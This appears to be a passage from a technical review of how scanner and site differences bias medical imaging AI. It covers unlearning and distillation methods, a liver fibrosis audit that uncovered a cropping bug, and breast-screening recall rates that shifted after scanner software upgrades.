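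### Training a network to forget the scanner

Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, built a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns the scan into a list of numbers. A predictor uses those numbers for the main task, and a scanner classifier uses the same numbers to guess the machine. After some ordinary training, each batch of scans goes through three steps:

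1. Adjust the extractor and the predictor to do the main task better.
2. Freeze the extractor and adjust the scanner classifier to identify the scanner as well as it can.
3. Freeze the scanner classifier and adjust the extractor to confuse it.

The third step minimises a "confusion loss". For N scanners, and a classifier that gives scanner k the probability pₖ,

confusion loss = −(1/N) × sum over all k of log pₖ

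This loss is smallest when the classifier gives every scanner the same probability. With three scanners, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give a loss of 3.08, and an even split gives 1.10. The second step is needed because a poor classifier can fail to identify the scanner even when the model's features still contain information about it.

An older method trains the feature extractor to maximise the scanner classifier's error. When Dinsdale and colleagues tried it on two collections, the classifier was right 7.2% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Reversing its answers would make them right about 93% of the time, so the features still contained information about the scanner.

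Their main task was to estimate a healthy person's age from a scan, using three collections from different Siemens scanners. The errors are in years:

| Training | UK Biobank (5,508 scans) | OASIS (813) | Whitehall II (452) | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Each scanner counts equally | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Each scanner counts equally, with unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

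Unlearning reduced the scanner classifier's accuracy to chance (33%). The age estimates improved slightly, and about half of that improvement came from giving each scanner equal weight. Cutting every collection to 452 scans, the undersampling method from the previous section, raised the age errors to between 3.5 and 5.8 years with ordinary training and left the scanner just as easy to identify.

On a collection the network hadn't trained on, unlearning lowered the error from 4.71 to 4.60 years for Whitehall II, from 4.45 to 4.07 for OASIS, and reportedly from 5.71 to 3.38 for UK Biobank. The 3.38 is suspicious because both it and its standard deviation match, to two decimals, the result for a network that did train on UK Biobank. One of the two results may be a copying mistake.

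One test used ABIDE, a brain MRI collection from 16 GE, Philips and Siemens scanners, with as few as 27 training scans per scanner. Accuracy at identifying the scanner fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.25% expected by chance. The error in predicting age fell at every site except one, whose volunteers were much older than the rest.

Unlearning has the same problem as ComBat when scanner and label are correlated, because removing scanner information also removes some of the information about the label. Dinsdale and colleagues chose training subjects from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two groups' ages overlapped by only ten years, then tested on all ages. With ordinary training, the error in predicted age was 9.7 years on UK Biobank and 13.6 on OASIS. Unlearning on every scan cut these errors to 4.2 and 4.3 years. Unlearning only on people in the overlapping age range, while still learning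 age from everyone, cut them to 3.9 and 4.0.

For a disease, the equivalent is to train the model to predict the diagnosis using everyone's scans, but to unlearn the scanner using only healthy people's scans. The unlearning steps need no diagnoses, so the healthy scans can come from another study, as long as the scanner and protocol are the same. But there must be healthy scans from every scanner, and Souza and colleagues judged that their 41 sites couldn't meet this condition.

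### Unlearning on Parkinson's scans

Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), a group with many of the same members, tried it anyway in *HarmonyTM*, using 1,817 scans from 83 centres and 23 scanner types. More than half the centres had fewer than ten scans, and dozens had scans only of healthy people. To keep the data private, they sent the network from centre to centre and trained it at each in turn. They also trained a version on all the data in one place. Both versions were trained to unlearn the scanner using every scan, not just those of healthy people.

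| Version | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place, before | 75% | 0.79 | 69% | 80% | 65% |
| One place, after | 74% | 0.81 | 75% | 73% | 30% |
| Travelling, before | 72% | 0.78 | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| Travelling, after | 76% | 0.82 | 83% | 69% | 30% |

The classifier identified the scanner with 30% accuracy, far above the 4% expected from random guessing, but it mostly predicted the two most common scanners, which supplied 37.5% of the test scans. The paper presents the four-point rise in the travelling network's accuracy as its main result, but the shift in errors is larger. Unlearning made both versions classify more people as ill, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, so a clinic would have to reset the threshold. The paper doesn't break down the results by scanner, so it isn't clear whether false alarms became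 more even between machines. The team also didn't test on data from a centre that had taken no part in training.

Dinsdale and colleagues had warned that unlearning on all the data could remove signs of the disease, but that apparently didn't happen here. One possible reason is that healthy people and patients shared many scanner types even when they were scanned at different centres, so scanner type was a weaker clue to the diagnosis than centre was.

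### Separating the features

Feature disentanglement separates the unwanted attribute from the disease features instead of trying to erase it. The network splits its features into two halves, using one to predict the disease and the other to predict the attribute, and training penalises statistical dependence between them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several such penalties with an adversarial classifier and with oversampling of the rare combinations of disease and attribute.

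The experiments used three datasets, each with an attribute that matched the label in 95% of the training images. For handwritten digits, the attribute was stroke thickness. For chest X-rays, the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and the attribute was the patient's sex. For OCT scans of the retina, the task was to find drusen (deposits linked to age-related eye disease), and the attribute was an artificial filter that imitated acquisition noise. The table gives the AUC on test images in which the correlation was reversed.

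| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation, like the mutual information behind G-AUDIT, is zero only if the two halves are independent. Another penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, did poorly. As Müller and Berens applied it, it measures whether the two halves have the same distribution, so two identical halves would get a perfect score despite being completely dependent. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that they suspect the penalty is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

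Oversampling alone did nearly as well as any other method on the chest X-rays, but the model's features still encoded the patient's sex. A simple classifier could predict sex from the disease half of the features with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% with distance correlation added and 50% by chance. Mutual information worked without oversampling but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with oversampling.

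The adversarial classifier was the older kind that Dinsdale and colleagues found unstable, so its weak result on the X-rays isn't direct evidence against the confusion loss. Also, none of the attributes was a real scanner, and a filter that is either present or absent is a much simpler target than 23 scanner types.

### Learning from a clean teacher

Most of these methods need a record of the scanner for each training image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, needed only a small clean dataset. (Two of the three work for a research arm of Canon, which makes scanners.) They trained a "teacher" network on 20% of the images, in which no shortcut was present. A "student" network then trained on the other 80%, which contained one. The student had to get the labels right and also match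 the teacher's predictions, both at its output and at layers inside the network:

student's loss = error on the labels + sum over the chosen layers of the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions

Inner layers are used because shortcuts appear at different depths. When the researchers added faint noise to every diseased chest X-ray to imitate the effect of an acquisition device, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. A small square in the image made it overconfident only in later layers.

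When the noise matched the label perfectly, an ordinary network trained to find a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.46 on X-rays from another hospital, compared with 0.73 for the student and 0.74 for a network trained only on clean images. The gap in sensitivity between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images was 100 points for the ordinary network, 38 for the student and 13 for the one trained on clean images. The gap was 83 points when the student matched the teacher only at the output. Group DRO left a gap of 99 points at a 95% correlation between noise and label.

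The method also narrowed but did not close the gap on SimBA, a set of artificial brain MRI scans in which a slight deformation of the brain went with the disease label in 65% of cases. On skin photographs with added noise, the student's gap was only 7 points.

All these shortcuts were artificial, so a clean subset was easy to obtain. With real scanners, a developer would have to assemble one from hospitals that scanned both patients and healthy people on the same machines. The remaining hospitals could still supply images for training the student, but the teacher would not have been trained on images from their scanners, so its guidance on those images could be wrong. A developer should also test the teacher by itself, because if the student does no better, the other 80% of the data has added nothing.

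## Liver MRI: testing on a scanner the model has never seen

Several of the brain MRI studies tested their corrections only on scanners that had also supplied training scans. A hospital that buys a new machine needs to know how well a model will work on a scanner that supplied no training scans. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, tested their own liver MRI models on such a scanner and found that a bug in their software had raised one model's score.

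The models estimate the stage of liver fibrosis, the scarring that chronic liver disease causes. Pathologists grade it from S1 (mild) to S4 (cirrhosis) by examining tissue from a biopsy or an operation. The grades are imprecise, since biopsies from the two lobes of one liver often differ by at least a stage. The 460 examinations came from three scanners at two Chinese hospitals:

| Scanner | Machine | Examinations | S1 | Cirrhosis (S4) |
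|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Philips Ingenia, 3 tesla | 157 | 55 (35%) | 60 (38%) |
| B1 | Siemens Skyra, 3 tesla | 230 | 39 (17%) | 140 (61%) |
| B2 | Siemens Aera, 1.5 tesla | 73 | 5 (7%) | 38 (52%) |

With these counts, a rule that used only the scanner would have a pooled AUC of 0.61 for cirrhosis.

The researchers trained two main models. A neural network used one series of images, taken about 20 minutes after injection of a contrast agent. A random forest, which combines the votes of 600 decision trees, used 198 measurements of shape, brightness and texture from up to seven series. Each model estimated a patient's probabilities of S2 or worse and of cirrhosis, and the researchers added the two to get a risk score.

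### Two ways to split the same examinations

In ordinary, or pooled, cross-validation, each fold mixes examinations from all three scanners. Every training set therefore includes every scanner, and the result estimates how well the model will do on new patients from those same machines.

A leave-one-scanner-out test trains the model on images from two scanners and tests it on images from the third, repeating this until each scanner has been held out once. It works like the site-preserved folds used for pathology slides, with one scanner per fold.

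Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out one source at a time, using 103,438 ECG recordings from five sources. They treated each source in turn as the new hospital, used the other four to predict the AUC there, and compared the prediction with the actual AUC. For one of their neural networks, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC by 0.112 on average, while leaving out one source at a time underestimated it by 0.006.

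However, the individual predictions from leaving out a source were more scattered, with a root-mean-square error of 0.137, not much better than the 0.159 of ordinary cross-validation. The leave-one-scanner-out test can therefore give a developer with a handful of scanners a nearly unbiased average, but a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

### An index that ignores differences between scanners

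Pritha and colleagues chose their main measure before calculating it for any model. They wanted to avoid the AUC, partly because scanner B2 had only five S1 patients and partly because a pooled AUC rises if a model merely separates scanners with different patients. Their within-scanner concordance index, or C index, is

C index = sum over scanners of (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / sum over scanners of all pairs

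A pair is two patients from the same scanner who have different stages. It is in the right order if the patient with the worse stage has the higher risk score. As with the AUC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model could give everyone scanned on B1 a risk of 1.5, everyone on B2 a risk of 1 and everyone on A a risk of 0.5. Every pair within a scanner would then be tied, so the C index would be 0.5, although the pooled AUC for cirrhosis would be 0.61. Adding a constant to all of one scanner's scores doesn't change the C index, so the index can't be used to check whether one threshold suits every scanner.

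The index weights each scanner by its number of pairs. Based on the counts above, B1 supplies about 60% of the pairs and B2 only 6% or 7%, so a model could fail completely on B2 and still have a good overall index.

### An empty crop that meant cirrhosis

Before taking most of its measurements, the software cuts out a box around the liver. The researchers had positioned the box by setting one corner in physical coordinates, which put it outside the liver for some image orientations. In 115 of the 460 examinations, the crop contained no liver, and the software recorded 189 of the 198 measurements as zero.

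The error affected 93 examinations on scanners A and B1, and 74 of them (80%) were from patients with cirrhosis, compared with 52% of all examinations on those two scanners. On B2 it affected 22 examinations, none from a patient with cirrhosis. A row of zeros was therefore associated with cirrhosis on A and B1 but with its absence on B2.

In pooled cross-validation, the training data included some of the affected B2 examinations, so the forest could learn both rules. The nine nonzero measurements probably helped it recognise the scanner, since they included raw image intensities. Its AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.726, which raised no concern. When the researchers trained the forest on A and B1 alone, its AUC on B2 was 0.171. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients without cirrhosis above those with it, and the researchers found the bug when they looked for the reason.

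Empty crops could explain the reversal. B2 had 35 patients without cirrhosis, and 22 of them had empty crops. If the forest ranked those 22 above every patient with cirrhosis, its AUC could be at most 13/35, or 0.37, even if it ranked everyone else perfectly. If it ranked the others roughly at chance, its AUC would be about 0.171.

The researchers then positioned the box by the liver outline itself, which removed every empty crop and barely changed the measurements of most other examinations. The forest's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 changed as follows:

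| Measurements | Pooled cross-validation | B2 left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| With the error | 0.726 | 0.171 |
| After the repair | 0.568 | 0.519 |

Fixing the bug lowered the pooled result, so much of the forest's apparent skill on B2 had come from the bug. Without it, the forest did little better than chance there.

Counting the liver voxels in each crop would have exposed the bug without a model. The leave-one-scanner-out test exposed it only because the association between empty crops and cirrhosis reversed on B2. If empty crops had been associated with cirrhosis on all three scanners, the bug would have raised the held-out score as well.

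To see whether other errors would stay hidden, the researchers corrupted between 10% and 50% of one scanner's examinations in 24 ways. The forest's pooled C index never changed by more than 0.013, but its index on the corrupted scanner fell by up to 0.090 when that scanner was left out of training. When the corruption was more common in advanced disease, the pooled index on the corrupted scanner could rise by up to 0.046. Telling scanners apart does not raise the C index, but an error that tracks disease within a scanner does.

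The leave-one-scanner-out test also missed small errors. Corrupting a random 10% of examinations lowered the held-out index by at most 0.004. The forest's held-out index was only 0.55 to 0.57 before any corruption, so it had little room to drop.

### Do corrections help on a new scanner?

After the bug was fixed, Pritha and colleagues compared the neural network with several alternatives. The C index in this table comes from the leave-one-scanner-out test. Scanner decodability is the AUC of a separate random forest trained to identify the scanner from the numbers a model works with.

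| Model | C index | Scanner decodability |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.646 | 0.935 |
| Network with random changes to contrast, blur and noise | 0.609 | 0.928 |
| Network with an adversarial scanner classifier | 0.640 | 0.857 |
| Network given two further series | 0.562 | 0.882 |
| Frozen general-purpose image network (DINOv2) | 0.599 | 0.998 |
| Random forest | 0.561 | 0.995 |
| Random forest after ComBat | 0.584 | 0.999 |
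| Logistic regression after ComBat | 0.643 | 0.999 |

None of these beat the plain network. The random image changes, a data augmentation meant to imitate other scanners, seemed to make it slightly worse (the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.073 to +0.002). The adversarial classifier, the older kind that Dinsdale and colleagues found unstable on brain scans, made no clear difference (−0.034 to +0.023) and removed only part of the scanner information.

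ComBat raised the forest's index a little. Logistic regression after ComBat did about as well as the network, but the researchers picked that combination after seeing its results. ComBat also needs a batch of scans from the new machine before it can correct any of them. If it isn't given the diagnoses, it may also remove some of the real difference in disease between patients scanned on different machines, as in the cortical thickness example.

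The choice of test affected which model looked best. When the training data included all three scanners, the network's C index was 0.750 and the forest's was 0.723, a difference that could be due to chance. The forest had a slightly higher pooled AUC for cirrhosis (0.785 against 0.780). On held-out scanners, the forest was 0.085 behind the network, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Some of the drop for both models probably comes from having less training data, since leaving out B1 removes half of the examinations.

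Five patients were also enough to reverse a ranking. Averaging the scores of the network and the forest gave a higher mean AUC than the network alone (0.651 against 0.627) over six combinations of scanner and task. Without the combination that depended on B2's five S1 patients, the network alone had the higher mean AUC (0.639 against 0.628). Each of those patients accounts for a fifth of the AUC in the excluded combination.

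B1 and B2 are both Siemens machines, so only the test on scanner A leaves a whole manufacturer out of training. The network did worst on A, with a C index of 0.578 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.65). Its AUC for cirrhosis on A was 0.843 with A in the training data and 0.571 without it.

The result on B2 is less trustworthy because the researchers had used that scanner to check earlier versions of both models. The network's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was higher when B2 was left out of training (0.717) than when it was included (0.587), which is consistent with those earlier checks having influenced the result. Excluding B2 from the comparison didn't change the conclusions. The network that outlines the liver was also trained on images from all three scanners, though not on fibrosis stages. All the liver results come from one dataset, and nobody has yet repeated the audit on patients from another.

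### A fourth scanner

The researchers who assembled the liver data held out images from a fourth scanner, from another manufacturer and hospital. In *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested nine independently developed models on the 70 patients scanned on it. The median AUC for cirrhosis was 0.783 on new patients from the familiar scanners and 0.611 on the fourth. The model that did best on the familiar scanners fell from 0.862 to 0.494.

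Part of that drop comes from differences in the patients' disease stages. Telling cirrhosis from S3 is harder than telling it from S1, so a scanner whose non-cirrhotic patients are mostly at S3 gives a lower AUC even if its images look the same. Liu and colleagues reweighted the non-cirrhotic patients from the familiar scanners to match the mix of stages on the new one. For a typical model, the difference in stages explained about 6 of the 20 points lost. The other 14 came from some mixture of the scanner, its settings, the hospital and unmeasured differences between patients.

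Two radiologists also did worse on the new scanner. The more experienced one fell from 0.818 to 0.667 and the less experienced one from 0.736 to 0.639, so these examinations were probably harder for anyone to read. Comparing a model's AUC on a new scanner with radiologists' performance on the same cases helps distinguish a failure to transfer from a difficult set of patients.

The best model on the fourth scanner was a random forest based on hand-defined measurements, with an AUC of 0.780 (0.66 to 0.90). Pritha and colleagues had adapted their forest from that team's design, but it was among the weakest models in the audit. Which kind of model transfers best seems to depend on the details of the model and on which scanner is left out.

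### A threshold of 0.5 on a new scanner

A C index above 0.5 doesn't guarantee useful decisions. Pritha and colleagues called a patient cirrhotic if the network gave a probability above 0.5. On held-out scanners, this was right for 62% of patients on A, 39% on B1 and 48% on B2, the same accuracy as calling nobody cirrhotic. They describe the decisions as largely collapsing to the majority answer, but most patients on B1 and B2 had cirrhosis, so "not cirrhotic" was the minority answer there. For the question of S2 or worse, the network was as accurate on A and B1 as answering yes for everyone.

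The new scanner may not be the only cause, because training gave extra weight to the rarer stages, which tends to lower the predicted probability of cirrhosis. On A, the network assigned 148 of the 157 patients to S3.

Choosing a new threshold with each scanner's own diagnoses raised accuracy to 64%, 74% and 71%. The researchers also tried a threshold that needs no diagnoses. It flags the same share of patients on the new scanner as had cirrhosis in training, which was 59%, and its accuracy was 54%, 57% and 67%. On A, it was less accurate than calling nobody cirrhotic, because only 38% of A's patients had cirrhosis.

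Adding 40 labelled examinations from scanner A to the forest's training data raised its AUC for cirrhosis on the rest of scanner A's patients from about 0.57 to 0.72.

### Encoding the scanner and relying on it

The decodability column ranges from 0.857 to 0.999, so the scanner was recognisable from every model's features. ComBat left it as recognisable as before. Decodability didn't predict the C index on new scanners. Across 13 sets of features, the rank correlation was −0.37, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). But nine of the 13 had a decodability above 0.99, so there was little variation to correlate. Decodability is therefore a poor way to choose between these models, but it may still be related to the C index.

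A network encodes the scanner if its features are enough to identify it, and relies on the scanner if changing that information would change its diagnosis. Encoding may come from the images alone, so *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain MRI, also runs its site classifiers on an untrained network and on the raw image to see how much of the site information was there before training.

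Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, noted that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses information such as a patient's race. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed an answer. Their test, ShorT, changes how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checks whether its errors change as a result:

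1. Add a second output to the diagnostic network that predicts the attribute, such as age.
2. Train many versions. In some, the second output pushes the shared features to encode age more strongly, and in others it pushes them to encode age less.
3. For each version, freeze the features and train a simple classifier to predict age from them. Its error measures the encoding.
4. Measure how much each version's sensitivity and false-positive rate vary with age.
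5. Calculate the correlation between encoding and that variation across all the versions. A clear correlation suggests a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a network that finds fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without, and stronger encoding of age was weakly correlated with more uneven errors (−0.22, where a negative value means the two rise together). The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers removed X-rays to widen the age gap to 11 years, and disappeared when they evened out the ages.

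They then compared versions whose features encoded age equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the odds of a positive result changed by about 2% per decade of age for versions trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data. Measuring how well age could be decoded from the features would therefore not have been enough to distinguish the fair versions from the unfair ones.

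ShorT can also suggest that a performance gap has a cause other than a shortcut. A network for skin conditions detected acne less often in older patients, and its features encoded age strongly. Varying the encoding had no clear effect on this gap, so Brown and colleagues suspect other causes, such as acne looking different in older skin. The evidence is weak, though, because the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

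An analyst could apply this method to scanners by replacing age with the scanner and measuring the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between scanners. The method needs networks that differ widely in how strongly they encode the scanner, and enough patients in each group. The liver audit had only four comparable networks, and their decodability was too similar, between 0.857 and 0.935. Their poor results on new scanners could come from reliance on the scanner or from unfamiliar images.

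Phuntsho and colleagues recommend a more direct test, changing the suspected cue while keeping the patient the same. This can be done by rescanning pathology slides. They cite ScanGen, a method that trains on the same specimens scanned on different machines. For predicting a mutation in the EGFR gene, it cut the variation in predictions between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121 and raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.768. For MRI, the equivalent would be to scan the same patients on several machines.

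Automated tools can blur the distinction. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 shortcut detectors. Many of them look for information about an attribute in the features, so they detect encoding. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none, so Cajas and colleagues advise users to leave those three out of the count. They also write that scanner identity predicted hip fractures with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score in Badgeley and colleagues' hip study was for recognising the scanner from the X-ray.

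### Lymph node slides from four hospitals

Pritha and colleagues repeated part of the audit on CAMELYON17, a public collection of lymph node slides. They used 25,853 small image patches from 51 patients at four hospitals, and trained a simple linear classifier to detect tumour from the features of three frozen networks. Phikon and Phikon-v2 had been trained on pathology slides and DINOv2 had not. The table gives the AUC for tumour:

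| Test set | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New patients, same hospitals | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| New hospital | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| New hospital, after ComBat | 0.876 | 0.933 | 0.921 |

DINOv2 had the largest drop, when it was tested on new patients instead of new patches from the same patients. Moving to a new hospital lowered the pathology networks' scores by only 0.013 and 0.028, and did not lower DINOv2's. The experiment confirms that putting patches from the same patients in both the training and test sets inflates results, but it provides little evidence about scanners.

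Corrections can also fail to help. ComBat lowered the AUC of both pathology networks. Tumour made up about 14% of the patches at two hospitals and 0.5% at a third, so ComBat may have treated some of the tumour signal as a hospital effect.

Classifiers could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features of all three networks (AUC 0.978 to 0.999). After the researchers standardised each hospital's features, a linear classifier could no longer do so. On the liver data, however, a random forest still identified the scanner perfectly after similar standardisation. A linear classifier can therefore miss information that a more flexible model could use.

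### Thirteen Siemens patients

Many studies have too few patients for a leave-one-scanner-out test to be informative. Naccour, Moawad and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification*, studied 55 patients in Innsbruck whose neck lymph nodes still looked abnormal on CT after treatment for head and neck cancer. They trained a model to tell nodes with living tumour from nodes without it, using the 42 patients scanned on GE machines, and tested it on the 13 scanned on Siemens machines. Of those 13, 6 had living tumour.

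On the Siemens patients, the model trained with augmentation (altered copies of the training scans) had an AUC of 0.881 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.00), and the model trained without it had an AUC of 0.786 (0.48 to 1.00). Six patients with living tumour and seven without make 42 pairs, of which the models ranked 37 and 33 correctly. The apparent benefit of augmentation is therefore four pairs, fewer than the seven that would change if one patient with living tumour moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

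The AUC of 0.881 was the highest the researchers obtained on these 13 patients, and other combinations of measurements and classifiers had AUCs as low as 0.30. Naccour and colleagues had tuned the augmentation on samples from all 55 patients, so the Siemens scans may have influenced the settings. They call the test exploratory and say it doesn't establish that the model works across scanners.

By a standard approximation, a test set would need about 95 patients with living tumour and 95 without, all scanned on the held-out manufacturer's machines, for an AUC of 0.88 to have a confidence interval of ±0.05.

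## Breast screening: recall rates after a new scanner or software version

Researchers deliberately held out one scanner to test the liver models on unfamiliar images. Software already in use can also receive unfamiliar images when a hospital replaces a machine or an engineer installs an update. Breast screening is a good place to see the effect because screening services track how many women they recall for further tests. In the UK, two people read each woman's mammograms, and services recall around 4% or 5% of women.

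### An upgrade in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial product, on the mammograms of 55,916 women who attended the region's screening service between April 2016 and March 2019. The images came from five X-ray units, all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic. The company had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

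Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1. At Kheiron's standard threshold of 0.1117, it flagged 47.7% of the women for recall, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was too low.

Kheiron then calculated a new threshold, 0.2938, from a sample of the service's own cases. This exposed a second problem, a jump in the share of women flagged on four of the five units, on a different date for each. The image headers showed that every jump coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but it flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it.

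The staggered upgrade dates make this strong evidence, because a change in the women attending would have affected all the units at about the same time. It should also have affected the human readers' recall rates. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. Cancer was not more common after the upgrade either (0.64% of women, against 0.84% before).

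Mackenzie and colleagues, who carried out the UK audit of mammography settings, attribute the jump to a change in image sharpness that people can hardly see. But they describe a fourfold increase caused by version 1.10, whereas the Aberdeen figures show roughly a threefold increase with version 1.8. Their explanation about sharpness therefore needs checking too.

In the end, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The results below are for 45,444 women whose images Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds. Screening found cancer in 303 of them.

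| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, standard threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds removed about 16,000 false alarms but missed 21 more cancers. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader. Resetting the thresholds also required diagnoses, starting with 200 women with confirmed cancer. The version 1.8 data included so few cancers that Kheiron needed 35 more from one of the upgraded units. Newer methods try to realign scores automatically without any diagnoses. The 0.95 AUC combines both software versions, so it isn't clear whether Mia ranked women equally well on each.

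de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, avoided the problem when they used Mia at the same service in 2023. They had all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines put on hold during the study. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team used thresholds based on the earlier data.

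Mia flagged 14.6% of the 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. The team suggests that natural variation or a machine update before the study began could be the cause, and the machines were running software version 1.10 by then. Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the gap in a sample this large. Mia's own update from version 2.0.1 to version 3 is another possible explanation.

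In that study, extra flags mostly added reading time. Senior readers looked again at the mammograms of 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged and the ordinary readers had not recalled. They recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. If a software update had tripled the number of flags, the readers would have had thousands of such cases to review.

### Google's system in the NHS

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on images of 115,973 women from five UK services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The system performed about the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But its flag rate differed between two Hologic models. It flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 scanned on the Lorad Selenia.

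The newer model accounted for only 6% of the Hologic exams, so the average for Hologic works out at 6.6%, almost the same as the 6.5% for all manufacturers. An auditor comparing manufacturers would have seen nothing wrong.

The images may not account for the whole gap between the two models. Each service had its own threshold, so the Dimensions machines may have been concentrated at services with lower thresholds. A larger share of first-time attenders is a poor explanation, because the system flagged only 7.1% of all women attending for the first time.

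Google's system then scored 9,266 women's mammograms at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, without influencing their care. The researchers had set the first threshold using the older images. After about two weeks they found that the system was flagging too many women, so they raised the threshold.

| | Service 1: system | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: system | Service 2: first reader |
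|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Raised threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was for the system to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the change, service 1 narrowly met it, while service 2 was still more than five points over.

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 both in the older images and in silent use. As in Aberdeen, the system ranked breasts well but its threshold was bad. The silent-use figure is based on only 73 women with cancer, whose cancers were all found by ordinary screening, so it can't show whether the system was better or worse than people at finding cancers that screening missed.

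Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess flags to a mixture of changes over the roughly eight years between the two sets of images, including the arrival of the Selenia Dimensions. They also note that human readers had become more specific, the mix of cases differed and rates varied a lot from week to week.

Stricter human readers would widen the gap between reader and system, but they can't change the system's own scores. More cancer can't explain much of the excess, since screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women and the excess was several times larger. Weekly variation is a weak explanation because both services started above 11%.

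The machines are the most likely main cause. Service 1 had used only Hologic machines in the older data, and the 11.3% flagged there is close to the 10.9% the system had flagged on the Selenia Dimensions. But the published silent-use rates are for whole services, so nobody can check this for each machine. The researchers had also replaced most women in the older sample who had no follow-up screen, and the women in silent use may have been harder to classify.

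### A scanner that lowered the scores

A new machine can also make software flag too few women, which is harder to notice because it creates no extra work. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI on 22,673 exams from a Swiss screening programme. According to an executive at its maker, iCAD, the company had trained the software mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images. The Swiss programme used Siemens, GE and Philips machines.

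The researchers first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then chose one for each machine in the same way. "Missed" refers to cancers that the programme's radiologists had found.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers missed, shared threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
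| Women flagged, separate thresholds | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers missed, separate thresholds | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

With the shared threshold, ProFound AI missed more than a third of the cancers on Philips machines. Cancers on those machines had a median score of 28 out of 100, compared with about 75 on the other two. Lowering the threshold recovered four of the twelve missed cancers. Blum and colleagues still judged performance on Philips to be poor, and suggested withdrawing the software from such a machine if necessary.

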